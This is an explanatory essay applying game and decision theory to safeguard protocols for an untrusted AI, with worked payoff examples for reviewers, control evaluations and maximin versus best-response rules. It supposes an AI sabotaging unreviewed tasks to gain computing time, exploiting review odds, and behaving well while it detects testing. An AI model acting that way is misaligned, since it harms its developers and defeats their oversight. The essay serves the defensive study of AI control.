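# Worst-case, best-response and ambiguity-averse models of an untrusted AI

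## The problem of testing an AI that may not be trustworthy

An AI is untrusted if its developers do not know its aims well enough to rule out that it would work against them. The term describes what the developers don't know, so an untrusted AI may well be harmless. The most capable systems of 2026 are all untrusted to some degree, since developers still have no guarantee that their systems will do what they intended, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

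*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two lines of defence. Developers can try to train an aligned model, meaning one whose aims match theirs, and they can also put measures around the model to limit the harm it does if the training has failed. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on alignment, explained the need for these measures by asking, if alignment fails, "how can we mitigate harm anyway?"

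The designer, the person or organisation that chooses the safeguards for a particular AI, has to answer that question. The answer takes the form of a protocol, a fixed set of rules under which the AI works and under which people or other programs check it. A control evaluation tests how well a protocol would work if the AI were trying to cause harm. The evaluation grades the protocol, so a protocol can fail it even though the AI that will run under it is harmless.

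Engineers usually use "control" to mean regulating a running system so that it does what its operators want despite disturbances, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. Controlling an untrusted AI is harder because the AI might change its behaviour in response to the controls, whereas the weather does not change in response to a thermostat. The agenda also warns that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. A designer therefore cannot watch the AI for a month and assume that it will keep behaving the same way, because a hostile AI that recognised the test would behave well during that month, just as a harmless one would.

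So the designer has to assume something about how a hostile AI would act, and the evaluation's result depends on that assumption. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the safeguard and the tasks the same and changed only the AI's assumed behaviour. The share of harmful attempts that the safeguard missed ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%.

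A developer can assume that an AI is untrustworthy without predicting that it will be. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Google DeepMind assumes for planning purposes that a powerful agent could be misaligned and could actively try to escape oversight. It has also analysed a million tasks by coding agents, and most of the incidents it has flagged so far came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or pursued a goal too hard. Planning for hostile agents despite this evidence is defensible, but it needs an argument, and game theory and decision theory provide the tools to make one.

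### Payoffs, strategies and best responses

A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for somebody. When an action can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities, its expected value is the average of their payoffs, weighted by probability. An action that has a payoff of 50 with probability 0.8 and −100 with probability 0.2 has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. By expected value, this action is as good as one with a certain payoff of 20, provided that the payoffs already reflect how much the person minds a large loss.

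In a game, each player's payoff depends on the other players' actions as well as their own. A best response is the action that best serves a player's goals, given what the others do. A game is zero-sum if one player gains exactly what the other loses.

Suppose a designer has time to check only one of two pieces of an AI's work, and a hostile AI can spoil one of them. If the designer misses the spoiled piece, the designer loses 10 and the AI gains 10. If the designer finds it, neither side gains or loses. A designer who always checks the first piece will lose 10 every time, because the AI's best response is to spoil the second. The designer can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the designer tosses a fair coin, the expected loss is 5 whichever piece the AI spoils. This is true even if the AI knows about the coin, as long as it cannot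 see how it lands. Any other odds would leave one piece unchecked more than half the time, and the AI could spoil that piece, so 5 is the smallest expected loss the designer can guarantee.

Designers usually fix the protocol first, and the AI then works under it. Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) defines it as a game in which the leader commits to an action, and the follower observes that action and gives its best response.

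Most conflicts are not zero-sum. An AI that wanted extra computing time would harm the designer somewhat, but it would gain nothing from ruining the designer's business. Its best response could leave the designer far better off than the most harmful action it could take.

### Risk and ambiguity

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and a designer may have no probability that a new AI is hostile. Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and ambiguity when they are not. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) define ambiguity as a situation in which a person can list the possible states of the world but puts no probability distribution on them. They give "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, as a synonym.

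The term "Knightian uncertainty" is a little unfair to Knight, as Machina and Siniscalchi's survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013) shows. Knight's 1921 distinction was about whether anyone could deduce the odds or count them from past frequencies. He thought that people without such odds would still form an estimate and act on it like any other probability. In the same year, John Maynard Keynes denied that people can always form such an estimate. He argued that when we set out for a walk, we are sometimes unable to call rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not.

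The standard example is an urn of 90 balls that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Thirty balls are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow, with anywhere from 0 to 60 of them black. Someone will draw one ball, and a bettor has to choose first between the top two bets below and then between the bottom two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
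| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose to bet on red rather than black, but on black or yellow rather than red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If P denotes the bettor's probabilities, the first choice implies P(red) > P(black). The second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red).

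The usual explanation is that people prefer options whose probabilities are known, which is called ambiguity aversion. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black wins with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on red or yellow wins with a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a shorter article by Siniscalchi under the same title, describes such a bettor with a set of priors instead of one probability distribution. The set contains every distribution that the bettor regards as possible. For the urn, that could be every distribution in which red has probability 1/3.

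Ellsberg offered the urn only as a thought experiment, but experimenters have since found the same pattern in students, business owners, actuaries and executives, according to Machina and Siniscalchi. The aversion to unknown odds shrank considerably when researchers asked people to price each bet separately instead of choosing between two. People also sometimes prefer unknown odds, especially when the chance of something good is small. But Kahn and Sarin found in 1988 that people tended to dislike ambiguity when they faced a small chance of a loss, which is probably how many designers see a hostile AI.

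Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that the typical choices are a mistake. If you prefer red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, then you should also prefer a coin toss between your two favourites to a coin toss between the two bets you rejected. But either coin toss wins $100 with probability 1/2, whatever colour is drawn, so Raiffa concluded that "Something must give!" The coin makes the bettor's expected result the same whatever the urn contains, just as it made the designer's expected result the same whatever the AI did when there were two pieces of work to check. K. R. W. Brewer replied in 1963 that the argument works only for someone who is free to bet on an event or against it. A designer seldom has that freedom, because a great deal can be lost if an AI proves hostile and there is usually no second bet that pays out in that case.

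### A designer with three options

The example for testing each decision rule has three options and three possible states of the AI. The designer can leave the AI unused, use it with close checks, or use it with light checks. The AI may be aligned, misaligned but careless, or misaligned and optimal. A careless AI works against the designer but does so badly, while an optimal one pursues its own ends as well as possible given the checks in place. The numbers are invented payoffs to the designer, measured relative to not using the AI.

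| Option | AI is aligned | AI is misaligned but careless | AI is misaligned and optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use it with close checks | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Use it with light checks | 100 | 20 | −200 |

Close checks take time and money, so an aligned AI yields 40 under them and 100 under light ones. If the AI is careless, close checks make up for some of this loss by catching more of its attempts to do damage. An optimal opponent does some damage even under close checks, and twenty times as much under light ones.

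The top row is easy to forget because a designer drawing up a protocol has usually already decided to use the AI, but it belongs in the table because adding an AI can leave a defender worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a game in which adding an AI lowers a defender's payoff from 3 to 2, and another in which an AI does harm even though it is on the defender's side. In the second game, the defender is either strong or weak, and the AI can prove to an attacker which it is. When the defender is strong, the AI does so, and the attacker stays away. This leads the attacker to treat silence as a sign of weakness and respond to it with a major attack. On average, the defender would do better without the AI. A promise by the AI to stay silent would help only if it were binding, because the AI would have good reason to break it whenever the defender was strong.

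In the language of decision theory, the rows are the choice set, the columns are the states, and each cell gives the designer's welfare for one action in one state. Dominitz and Manski describe choosing in two steps. First, the designer eliminates every dominated action, meaning one for which some other action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees on this step. The designer then chooses among the remaining actions, but there is no agreed best way to do this because the best action generally differs from state to state.

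No option in the example is dominated, so the choice depends on the second step. Light checks are best if the AI is aligned, close checks if it is careless, and not using it if it is optimal. This result depends on which states the table includes. Without the column for an optimal AI, close checks would beat leaving the AI unused in both remaining states, and the designer could eliminate non-use. Dominitz and Manski make the general point that the chosen action can vary markedly with the list of states, even when the options, payoffs and rule stay the same. They warn that a designer can leave out a state because of a belief with no credible basis, or include so many states that the available evidence no longer affects the choice.

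### What the AI will do, and how to choose when that is unknown

Ellsberg's urn can also show why two different questions about an untrusted AI are easily confused. Suppose that someone who profits from the bettor's losses fills the urn after hearing the bet. If the bet is on black, this opponent puts in 60 yellow balls, and the bet cannot win. A bet on red still wins one time in three. If the bet is on red or yellow, the opponent puts in 60 black balls, and the bet wins one time in three. A bet on black or yellow wins two times in three whatever the opponent does. A bettor who expects such an opponent will therefore choose red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow. People who suspect nobody and merely dislike unknown odds typically make the same choices.

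The suspicious bettor has a model of what the opponent will do, while the other bettor has a rule for choosing without knowing. "Assume the worst" can mean either a claim that the AI is hostile and highly capable or an instruction to judge each option by its worst outcome, without assuming anything about how likely that outcome is. The second is the decision rule called maximin.

Under both readings, the designer looks at the right-hand column of the three-option table, but the two differ in how the designer responds to evidence. A designer who believes that the AI is hostile should become less cautious as evidence to the contrary comes in, whereas one who uses maximin has no probabilities to revise and will keep looking at the right-hand column until something rules it out altogether.

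The remedies differ too. Kim (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, proposes to treat AI oversight as a game between defenders and attackers, and counts as attackers "malicious actors, misaligned contributors, or worst-case failure modes". A malicious actor has goals, so a defender may deter one by making an attack less worthwhile. A worst-case failure mode is just the worst outcome the defender thinks possible, so it has no goals and can't be deterred. Grouping the two is mathematically convenient, but the deterrence Kim hopes to bring to AI oversight can only work on the malicious actor.

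A designer can combine almost any model of the AI with almost any decision rule. Someone who thinks an AI is probably aligned may still choose by the worst case, and someone who thinks it is probably hostile may choose by expected value. Evidence about how developers trained the AI, what it did in tests and what went wrong in use can inform the designer's model of it and reduce their ignorance, but it does not determine which rule to use for the ignorance that remains. Decision theory does not settle that choice either. Dominitz and Manski point out that it ranks none of the leading rules as more intelligent than the others.

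## Three assumptions about how the AI will act

A designer can assume that the AI will do whatever is worst for the designer, whatever is best for itself, or whatever some model predicts.

Let x be the protocol and y the AI's action. U(x, y) is the designer's expected payoff and V(x, y) is the AI's. The protocol can be a mixed strategy, in which case x stands for the probabilities the designer has chosen.

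Under the worst-case assumption, the designer solves:

max over x of [ min over y of U(x, y) ]

For each protocol, the designer finds the AI action that would do the most harm, then picks the protocol for which that harm is smallest. The formula is the same as the one for maximin and does not include the AI's payoff V.

Under the best-response assumption, the designer solves:

max over x of U(x, b(x)), where b(x) is the y that maximises V(x, y)

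Here b(x) is the AI's best response to the protocol, as in a leader-follower game with the designer as the leader.

With a behaviour model, the designer has a prediction p(y) of how likely each action is, and solves:

max over x of the sum over y of p(y) × U(x, y)

Here the designer best-responds to a prediction p of the AI's behaviour, which stays the same whatever protocol x the designer chooses. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays Scissors. Choosing at random is safe against any opponent, but always playing Rock would beat this one every time. Other behaviour models let the prediction vary with the protocol, so that the AI usually, but not always, takes the action with the highest payoff for it.

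### Two tasks and one reviewer

Suppose an AI does two tasks and will sabotage one of them. Task A might be work on a payment system, which the AI has little reason to break. Task B might be work on the software that allocates computing time, which the AI would like more of. The designer has one reviewer, who checks task A with probability x and task B otherwise. If the reviewer checks the sabotaged task, nobody gains or loses anything. If not, the payoffs are as follows.

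| Sabotaged task | Designer's loss if unreviewed | AI's gain if unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 8 |

Task A goes unreviewed with probability 1 − x, so if the AI sabotages it, on average the designer loses 10(1 − x) and the AI gains 2(1 − x). Task B goes unreviewed with probability x, so if the AI sabotages it, on average the designer loses 4x and the AI gains 8x.

A designer who assumes the worst case chooses x to minimize the larger of 10(1 − x) and 4x. Raising x lowers the first and raises the second, so the best x makes them equal. This gives x = 5/7, and the designer loses 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever task the AI sabotages.

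A designer who assumes that the AI pursues its own gains can use a method that Conitzer describes. For each action the AI could take, the designer finds the best protocol that would lead the AI to take it, then compares the results. The AI prefers to sabotage A when 2(1 − x) is greater than 8x, which means x is below 0.2, and the designer then loses more than 8. Above 0.2 the AI prefers B and the designer loses 4x, so the designer sets x just above 0.2 and expects to lose about 0.8. This leaves A, the more valuable task, unreviewed almost 80% of the time, because the designer expects the AI to attack B. If the AI attacks A instead, the designer loses about 8.

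Finally, suppose the designer has watched the AI sabotage B in every test and assumes that it always will. The best response to that prediction is x = 0, with a predicted loss of 0. But if the AI adapts, it will sabotage A instead, because it gains 2 from A and nothing from B, and the designer will lose 10.

A less extreme model predicts that the AI will sabotage A with probability q, which gives a predicted loss of 10q(1 − x) + 4(1 − q)x. For a given q, this is linear in x, so the best x is 0 or 1 unless q is exactly 2/7, in which case every x is equally good. A designer who fully trusts the model therefore still checks the same task every time, and a small change in q can switch all the checking to the other task.

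The table gives the designer's expected loss under the three protocols, with 0.21 standing in for "just above 0.2".

| Protocol | AI sabotages A | AI sabotages B | AI pursues its own gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5/7 (worst case) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| x = 0.21 (AI's best response) | 7.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| x = 0 (AI always sabotages B) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the top row, nothing the AI does can leave the designer worse off than expected. If the AI does have the goals in the example, this security lowers the designer's payoff by about 2 compared with the middle row.

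### Why the worst case and the best response differ

If the AI's gains were equal to the designer's losses, 10 on A and 4 on B, the AI would switch between tasks where 10(1 − x) = 4x, which is again x = 5/7. In every zero-sum game, V = −U, and the action that is best for the AI is also the worst for the designer, so the first two formulas become the same.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 adds something less obvious. In a two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies,

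max over x of [ min over y of U(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of U(x, y) ]

On the left the designer commits first, and on the right the AI does. In the zero-sum version of the example, an AI that had to commit first would sabotage A with probability 2/7. The designer would then lose 4 × 5/7 if the reviewer checked A and 10 × 2/7 if the reviewer checked B. Both are about 2.86, the same loss as when the designer commits first. So in a zero-sum game it makes no difference to the designer whether the AI knows the odds. The designer's maximin strategies are also the best ones to commit to and the ones that appear in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

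All this depends on directly opposed goals. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory, which described what a player can secure even against an opponent "guided by the desire to inflict a loss". An opponent whose goals are merely different from the player's has no such desire.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The attacker gains at least 2 from attacking the first target, guarded or not, and at most 1 from attacking the second. An attack on the first target costs the defender 1 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. An attack on the second costs the defender 3 if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded. Maximin puts the guard on the second target, where the largest loss is possible. But the attacker always chooses the first target,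 so the defender loses 1, and guarding the first target would have prevented that loss.

Ismail shows how fragile maximin can be when goals differ. He starts with a game in which one player's maximin strategy guarantees 3, and then gives each player an extra option. A player who uses it gets at most 0, and the other player loses a tiny amount unless they use it too. The opponent would have to give up a positive payoff to use this option, so there is little reason to fear it. But it makes the worst outcome of every old strategy slightly negative, so a maximin player now chooses the new option, and the guarantee falls from 3 to 0. A designer who uses maximin could abandon a useful AI because of a slightly harmful action that would never serve the AI's goals.

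The case for assuming a best response is therefore strong when the designer knows what the AI wants. But with an untrusted AI, V is what the designer has least reason to be confident about. If the AI in the two-task example gained 3 from sabotaging A instead of 2, it would prefer A whenever x was below 3/11, or about 0.27. A designer who had chosen x = 0.21 would then lose 7.9 to an AI that was behaving rationally. Ganzfried (2022) similarly points out in *Safe Equilibrium* that opponents who seem irrational may simply assess the payoffs differently from the player trying to predict them.

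### Protecting the designer or holding down the AI

People often use "maximin" and "minimax" as if they meant the same thing, and in two-player zero-sum games they recommend the same strategies. In other games they don't. Maximin protects the designer's own payoff. Minimax holds down the opponent's, by choosing x to make the AI's best possible gain as small as possible:

min over x of [ max over y of V(x, y) ]

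In the two-task example, the AI can gain the larger of 2(1 − x) and 8x. This is smallest at x = 0.2, where the AI gains 1.6 from sabotaging either task. If the designer instead guards against the largest loss by making the maximin choice of x = 5/7, the AI could gain 5.71 by sabotaging B, more than three times as much.

The two rules also require different knowledge. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) points out that maximin depends only on a player's own payoffs, while minimax requires the opponent's. A designer usually knows roughly what a failure of the payment system would cost, but knows much less about what the AI would gain from it. This is a practical reason to use maximin even when the AI's goals are probably not opposed to the designer's.

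Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, where guarding the target under attack benefits the defender by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the target. Minimax guards each a third of the time because all three are equally attractive to the attacker. Maximin guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 respectively. The target where guarding helps least gets the most, because it needs the most guarding to make an attack there no worse for the defender than an attack elsewhere.

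### What Korzhyk and colleagues proved

The two-task example is a security game, a class of games that Korzhyk and colleagues studied because of two real systems. One helped schedule police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and the other helped assign air marshals to American flights. In these games, an attacker chooses one target and a defender has limited resources to cover targets. Covering a target must make an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but each side can otherwise value the targets in any way.

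In every such game, the defender's minimax strategies are exactly those it plays in some Nash equilibrium. To prove this, Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. They then rescale the probability of an attack on each target to compensate for the change in the defender's payoffs there, so the defender ranks the ways of covering the targets just as before. The defender's equilibrium strategies are therefore the same in both games, and in the zero-sum game they are the minimax strategies.

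The equilibria are also provably interchangeable. If each player chooses a strategy from some equilibrium, the result is an equilibrium even if they chose from different ones. A mismatch between the defender's choice of equilibrium and the other player's therefore does no harm, whereas in other games it easily can.

The result about leader-follower games also requires that a resource able to cover a set of targets can cover any part of that set. Every optimal strategy for a defender whom the attacker observes is then also a minimax strategy and a Nash strategy. The reviewer in the two-task example checks one task at a time, so the condition holds. The optimal strategy in this example is also unique, x = 0.2, under the usual assumption that an AI indifferent between the tasks picks the one better for the designer.

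The condition fails if a guard has to cover targets in fixed pairs, as an air marshal does when flying out and back. In one example, a defender whom the attacker can observe covers a certain pair half the time, to keep the attacker interested in the less harmful target. If the attacker cannot observe the defender, the defender cannot steer the attack and covers that pair all the time.

The result also fails when the attacker can hit more than one target at a time. Suppose an attacker can hit two of three targets. If the first is attacked, the defender loses 11 when it is unguarded and 10 when it is guarded. For each of the others, the defender loses 3 when it is unguarded and nothing when it is guarded. If the attacker observes the defender, the defender guards the first target two-thirds of the time to make it less attractive. Otherwise the defender never guards it, because doing so would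 reduce the loss by only 1.

Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each setting to see how often the leader-follower strategy failed to be a Nash strategy. With one attack and larger sets of targets, this happened in fewer than 6% of games, but with two or three attacks it was common. The case of multiple attacks matters for AI because a system that does thousands of tasks could sabotage more than one.

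### If the AI cannot observe the protocol

In the two-task example, the designer's loss depends heavily on whether the AI knows the odds, even though both strategies set x to 0.2.

If the AI cannot observe x, the game is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy. The reviewer checks A with probability 0.2, so the AI does equally well by sabotaging either task. The AI sabotages A with probability 2/7, which makes checking A as useful to the designer as checking B. The designer then loses 2.86 on average, compared with 0.8 when the AI knows the odds and sabotages B. Secrecy raises the designer's average loss by about 2 because the designer cannot steer the AI away from A if the AI cannot see how A is protected.

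von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a general version of this advantage. The set of payoffs that a leader can get by committing to a mixed strategy is at least as good as the set of payoffs from the Nash equilibria of the game without commitment.

The advantage depends on what the AI observes. If the AI can see which task the reviewer is about to check, and not just the odds, it will sabotage the other one. The designer's best protocol is then to check A every time and lose 4. So the designer does best when the AI knows only the odds, and worst when it knows which task will be checked.

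The commitment also has to be binding. Once the AI has settled on B, the designer would like to send the reviewer to B every time. An AI that expects the designer to do so will sabotage A. So announcing x = 0.21 is not enough if staff can quietly change the schedule.

An AI may also have to infer the odds from past reviews. Suppose x = 0.21, and the AI has seen 20 reviews and takes the share that went to A as the true probability. It will see fewer than four reviews of A about 37% of the time, conclude that x is below 0.2, and sabotage A. The designer's average loss is then about 3.4, worse than under maximin. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies such imperfect observation more generally. It includes a zero-sum example in which the leader benefits from the follower's uncertainty, and a non-zero-sum example in which that uncertainty always hurts the leader.

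Korzhyk and colleagues consider a designer who does not know whether the other side can observe the protocol and assigns a probability to that. A strategy that is both optimal for an observed leader and a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium strategy whatever the probability is. In the two-task example, that strategy is x = 0.2. If there is an even chance that the AI knows the odds, the designer's expected loss is about 1.83, halfway between 0.8 and 2.86.

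There is still a good argument for maximin when the AI cannot observe x. Choosing x = 5/7 guarantees a loss of 2.86, the same as the equilibrium loss. The equilibrium choice, x = 0.2, gives that loss only if the AI sabotages A with probability 2/7, and the loss could be as high as 8. John Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable", because the equilibrium gives the players no more than maximin would guarantee them, and argued in 1966 that players should use maximin in them. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler tended to agree in 1972. Pruzhansky (2013) reports in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* that, when players use all their options in equilibrium, maximin guarantees the equilibrium payoff under fairly general conditions.

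Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games in which both players get more by using maximin than they would in any Nash equilibrium, and the result still holds after small changes to the payoffs. However, the comparison assumes that both sides use maximin, and a designer has no particular reason to expect that of an AI.

### Ties and nearly optimal responses

At exactly x = 0.2, the AI gains 1.6 from either task. The designer loses 0.8 if the AI picks B and 8 if it picks A. In the standard solution of a leader-follower game, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, which is a strange thing to assume about an AI that may be hostile.

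The usual defence is that the leader can break the tie. At x = 0.21 the AI strictly prefers B, and the designer loses only 0.04 more. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed that for most games the leader can get as close as they like to the favourable payoff, even if the follower breaks ties against them.

The defence can fail when the leader is limited in how it can combine resources. In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) describe a guard with fixed patrol schedules. The guard's payoff in the standard solution is −1/3, but this relies on the attacker choosing a particular target, and no small change of schedule makes the attacker strictly prefer that target. With small changes the guard can get at most about −2/3, while a quite different schedule would guarantee nearly −1/2.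 Guo, Gan and colleagues also note that ties are common in security games, because a planner who wastes no resources on over-protecting targets tends to leave the attacker with several equally good ones.

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that when there are several followers, the leader should not count on the equilibrium it likes best, because that equilibrium may be bad for the followers. The pessimistic leader in that paper plans for the worst equilibrium the followers could settle on. The same reasoning would apply to a designer with several AIs working under one protocol.

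Even where the small adjustment works, the designer remains close to a large loss. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in almost all games, the optimal commitment either involves no randomness or is unstable, meaning that the follower has another, equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. In the two-task example, the designer lowers x to reduce the loss from B and stops only because the AI is about to switch to A, which would be much worse. Zero-sum games are an exception, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

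Moving slightly away from the edge doesn't help much if the AI makes small mistakes or is willing to accept a slightly smaller gain. At x = 0.21, it gains 1.68 from B and 1.58 from A. By choosing A, it gives up 0.10 and can raise the designer's loss from 0.84 to 7.90.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by assuming that the follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below its best, and that it picks the one that is worst for the leader. The assumption applies whether the follower has misjudged the odds or the leader has misjudged the follower's payoffs. In the two-task example, the designer can rule out sabotage of A by setting x = (2 + δ)/10, and then loses 0.8 + 0.4δ. If δ = 1, the designer checks A 30% of the time and loses 1.2. Once δ reaches about 5.14, x reaches 5/7 and the designer is back to the maximin strategy.

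Gan and colleagues prove that δ connects the two assumptions in a similar way in every leader-follower game. As δ grows, the payoff the leader can guarantee never rises, and it never falls below the maximin value. A protocol designed for either extreme can lose much more than one designed for a specific δ. With δ = 1, for example, the leader-follower protocol could lose about 8 and the maximin protocol 2.86, compared with 1.2 for the protocol designed for that δ.

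Ganzfried's safe equilibrium combines the assumptions differently. With probability ε, the opponent does whatever is worst for the player, and otherwise it plays its own best response. In one of his games with three targets, the Nash strategy is best when ε is below about 0.31, maximin is best when ε is above about 0.57, and a third strategy is better than either in between. The two-task example has no such middle range. If ε is the probability that the AI is purely destructive, and the AI otherwise plays its best response knowing the odds, the designer's expected loss for x between 0.2 and 5/7 is 4x(1 − ε) + 10(1 − x)ε. This falls as x rises only if ε is greater than 2/7, so the designer should keep x just above 0.2 if ε is below 2/7 and raise it to 5/7 if ε is higher. To use this threshold, the designer needs at least a rough estimate of ε.

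## Rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown

A decision rule picks an option from a table of payoffs. The earlier three-option example is enough to distinguish the main rules. Leaving the AI unused always yields 0. Close checks yield 40 with an aligned AI, 30 with a careless one and −10 with an optimal one, while light checks yield 100, 20 and −200 respectively.

U(x, s) is the designer's payoff from option x in state s. The designer must pick one option and cannot randomize, so randomizing between options matters below only where an axiom mentions it.

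An axiom in this field is a condition that a person's choices ought to meet, such as never preferring an option that is worse in every state. Much of the argument over rules is about axioms, because often only one rule satisfies all the axioms on a short list. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) was an early comparison of rules by the axioms they satisfy. Stoye's *Statistical decisions under ambiguity* (2011) derived expected utility, maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret from axioms within one framework.

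### Expected utility

A designer who can put a probability p(s) on every state solves:

max over x of the sum over s of p(s) × U(x, s)

Suppose the designer thinks the AI is careless with probability 8% and optimal with probability p, which leaves 92% − p for an aligned AI. The expected payoff is 40(0.92 − p) + 30 × 0.08 − 10p, or 39.2 − 50p, for close checks and 93.6 − 300p for light checks. Light checks are best if p is below about 21.8%, and close checks are best from there up to about 78%. Above that, the designer does best not to use the AI.

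The axiom behind this rule is Leonard Savage's 1954 sure-thing principle. If two options have the same payoff in some state, that shared payoff should not affect the choice between them. The typical choices in Ellsberg's urn violate the principle. A bet on red and a bet on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that shared payoff to $100 turns them into bets on red or yellow and on black or yellow, and most people reverse their preference. Savage proved that anyone who obeys this principle and a few other axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution.

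The theorem doesn't provide the probability distribution. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes a couple who look up their risk of heart disease on five medical websites. The estimates of ten-year risk range from 25% to 53% for the husband and from 11% to 27% for the wife. Those estimates are based on data from many patients, and nobody has comparable data on hostile AIs. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that it is more rational to admit ignorance than to choose a number arbitrarily and base important decisions on it.

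The principle of insufficient reason is an old rule that gives every state the same probability. In the example, close checks would have an expected payoff of 20 and light checks about −27, so the designer would choose close checks. But the result depends on how finely the designer divides the states. If the designer splits the aligned state into four, perhaps by the kind of work the AI is best at, there are six states and an aligned AI has probability 4/6. Light checks then have an expected payoff of about 37 and close checks about 30, although the designer has no new information. Machina and Siniscalchi repeat a similar objection from Keynes. Someone with no information might think a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and also as likely to live in England as in France, which together imply that he has no chance of living in Scotland or Wales.

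### Maximin and the Hurwicz weight

Abraham Wald's maximin rule needs no probabilities:

max over x of [ min over s of U(x, s) ]

The worst payoffs are 0 for leaving the AI unused, −10 for close checks and −200 for light checks, so leaving the AI unused is the maximin choice. It would still be the choice if close checks yielded four million with an aligned AI, because they could also lose 10. Results like this lead people to call the rule overcautious.

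In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking the best case into account too. With a Hurwicz weight α on the worst case, the designer solves:

max over x of [ α × min over s of U(x, s) + (1 − α) × max over s of U(x, s) ]

Hurwicz himself set the weight on the best case and gave the worst case the remainder, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). That is equivalent to the version here, where α is the weight on the worst case. Leaving the AI unused scores 0, close checks score 40 − 50α and light checks score 100 − 300α. The designer therefore uses light checks if α is below 0.24 and close checks if it is between 0.24 and 0.8, and leaves the AI unused if it is higher. At α = 1 the rule is maximin.

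The careless AI doesn't affect any of these scores. Hurwicz studied all rules that depend only on the best and worst cases, and he found harmless-looking axioms that force a designer to use one. Rankings must be consistent, and an option that is better in every state must rank higher. It must not matter which state has which payoff. And if two options each have the same payoff in both of two states, merging those states must not change how the options compare.

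Suppose one option pays 0, 100 and 100 in three states, and another pays 100, 0 and 0. Each option pays the same in the second state as in the third, so the designer can merge those two states. The first option then pays 0 and 100, and the second pays 100 and 0. They are equally good, since it doesn't matter which state carries which payoff. For the same reason, 100, 0, 0 is as good as 0, 0, 100 in the original three states. So 0, 100, 100 is exactly as good as 0, 0, 100, even though it pays 100 more in the second state and the same in the other two.

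That is hard to accept, and the axioms become inconsistent if one adds that an option which is never worse and sometimes better must rank strictly higher. A designer could avoid this case by eliminating dominated options before applying the rule, but a tiny change brings the problem back. A second kind of close checks could have payoffs of 41, −5 and −10 instead of 40, 30 and −10. Neither kind dominates the other, but for any α below 1 the Hurwicz rule ranks the new kind higher because it gains 1 with an aligned AI, even though it does 35 worse against a careless one.

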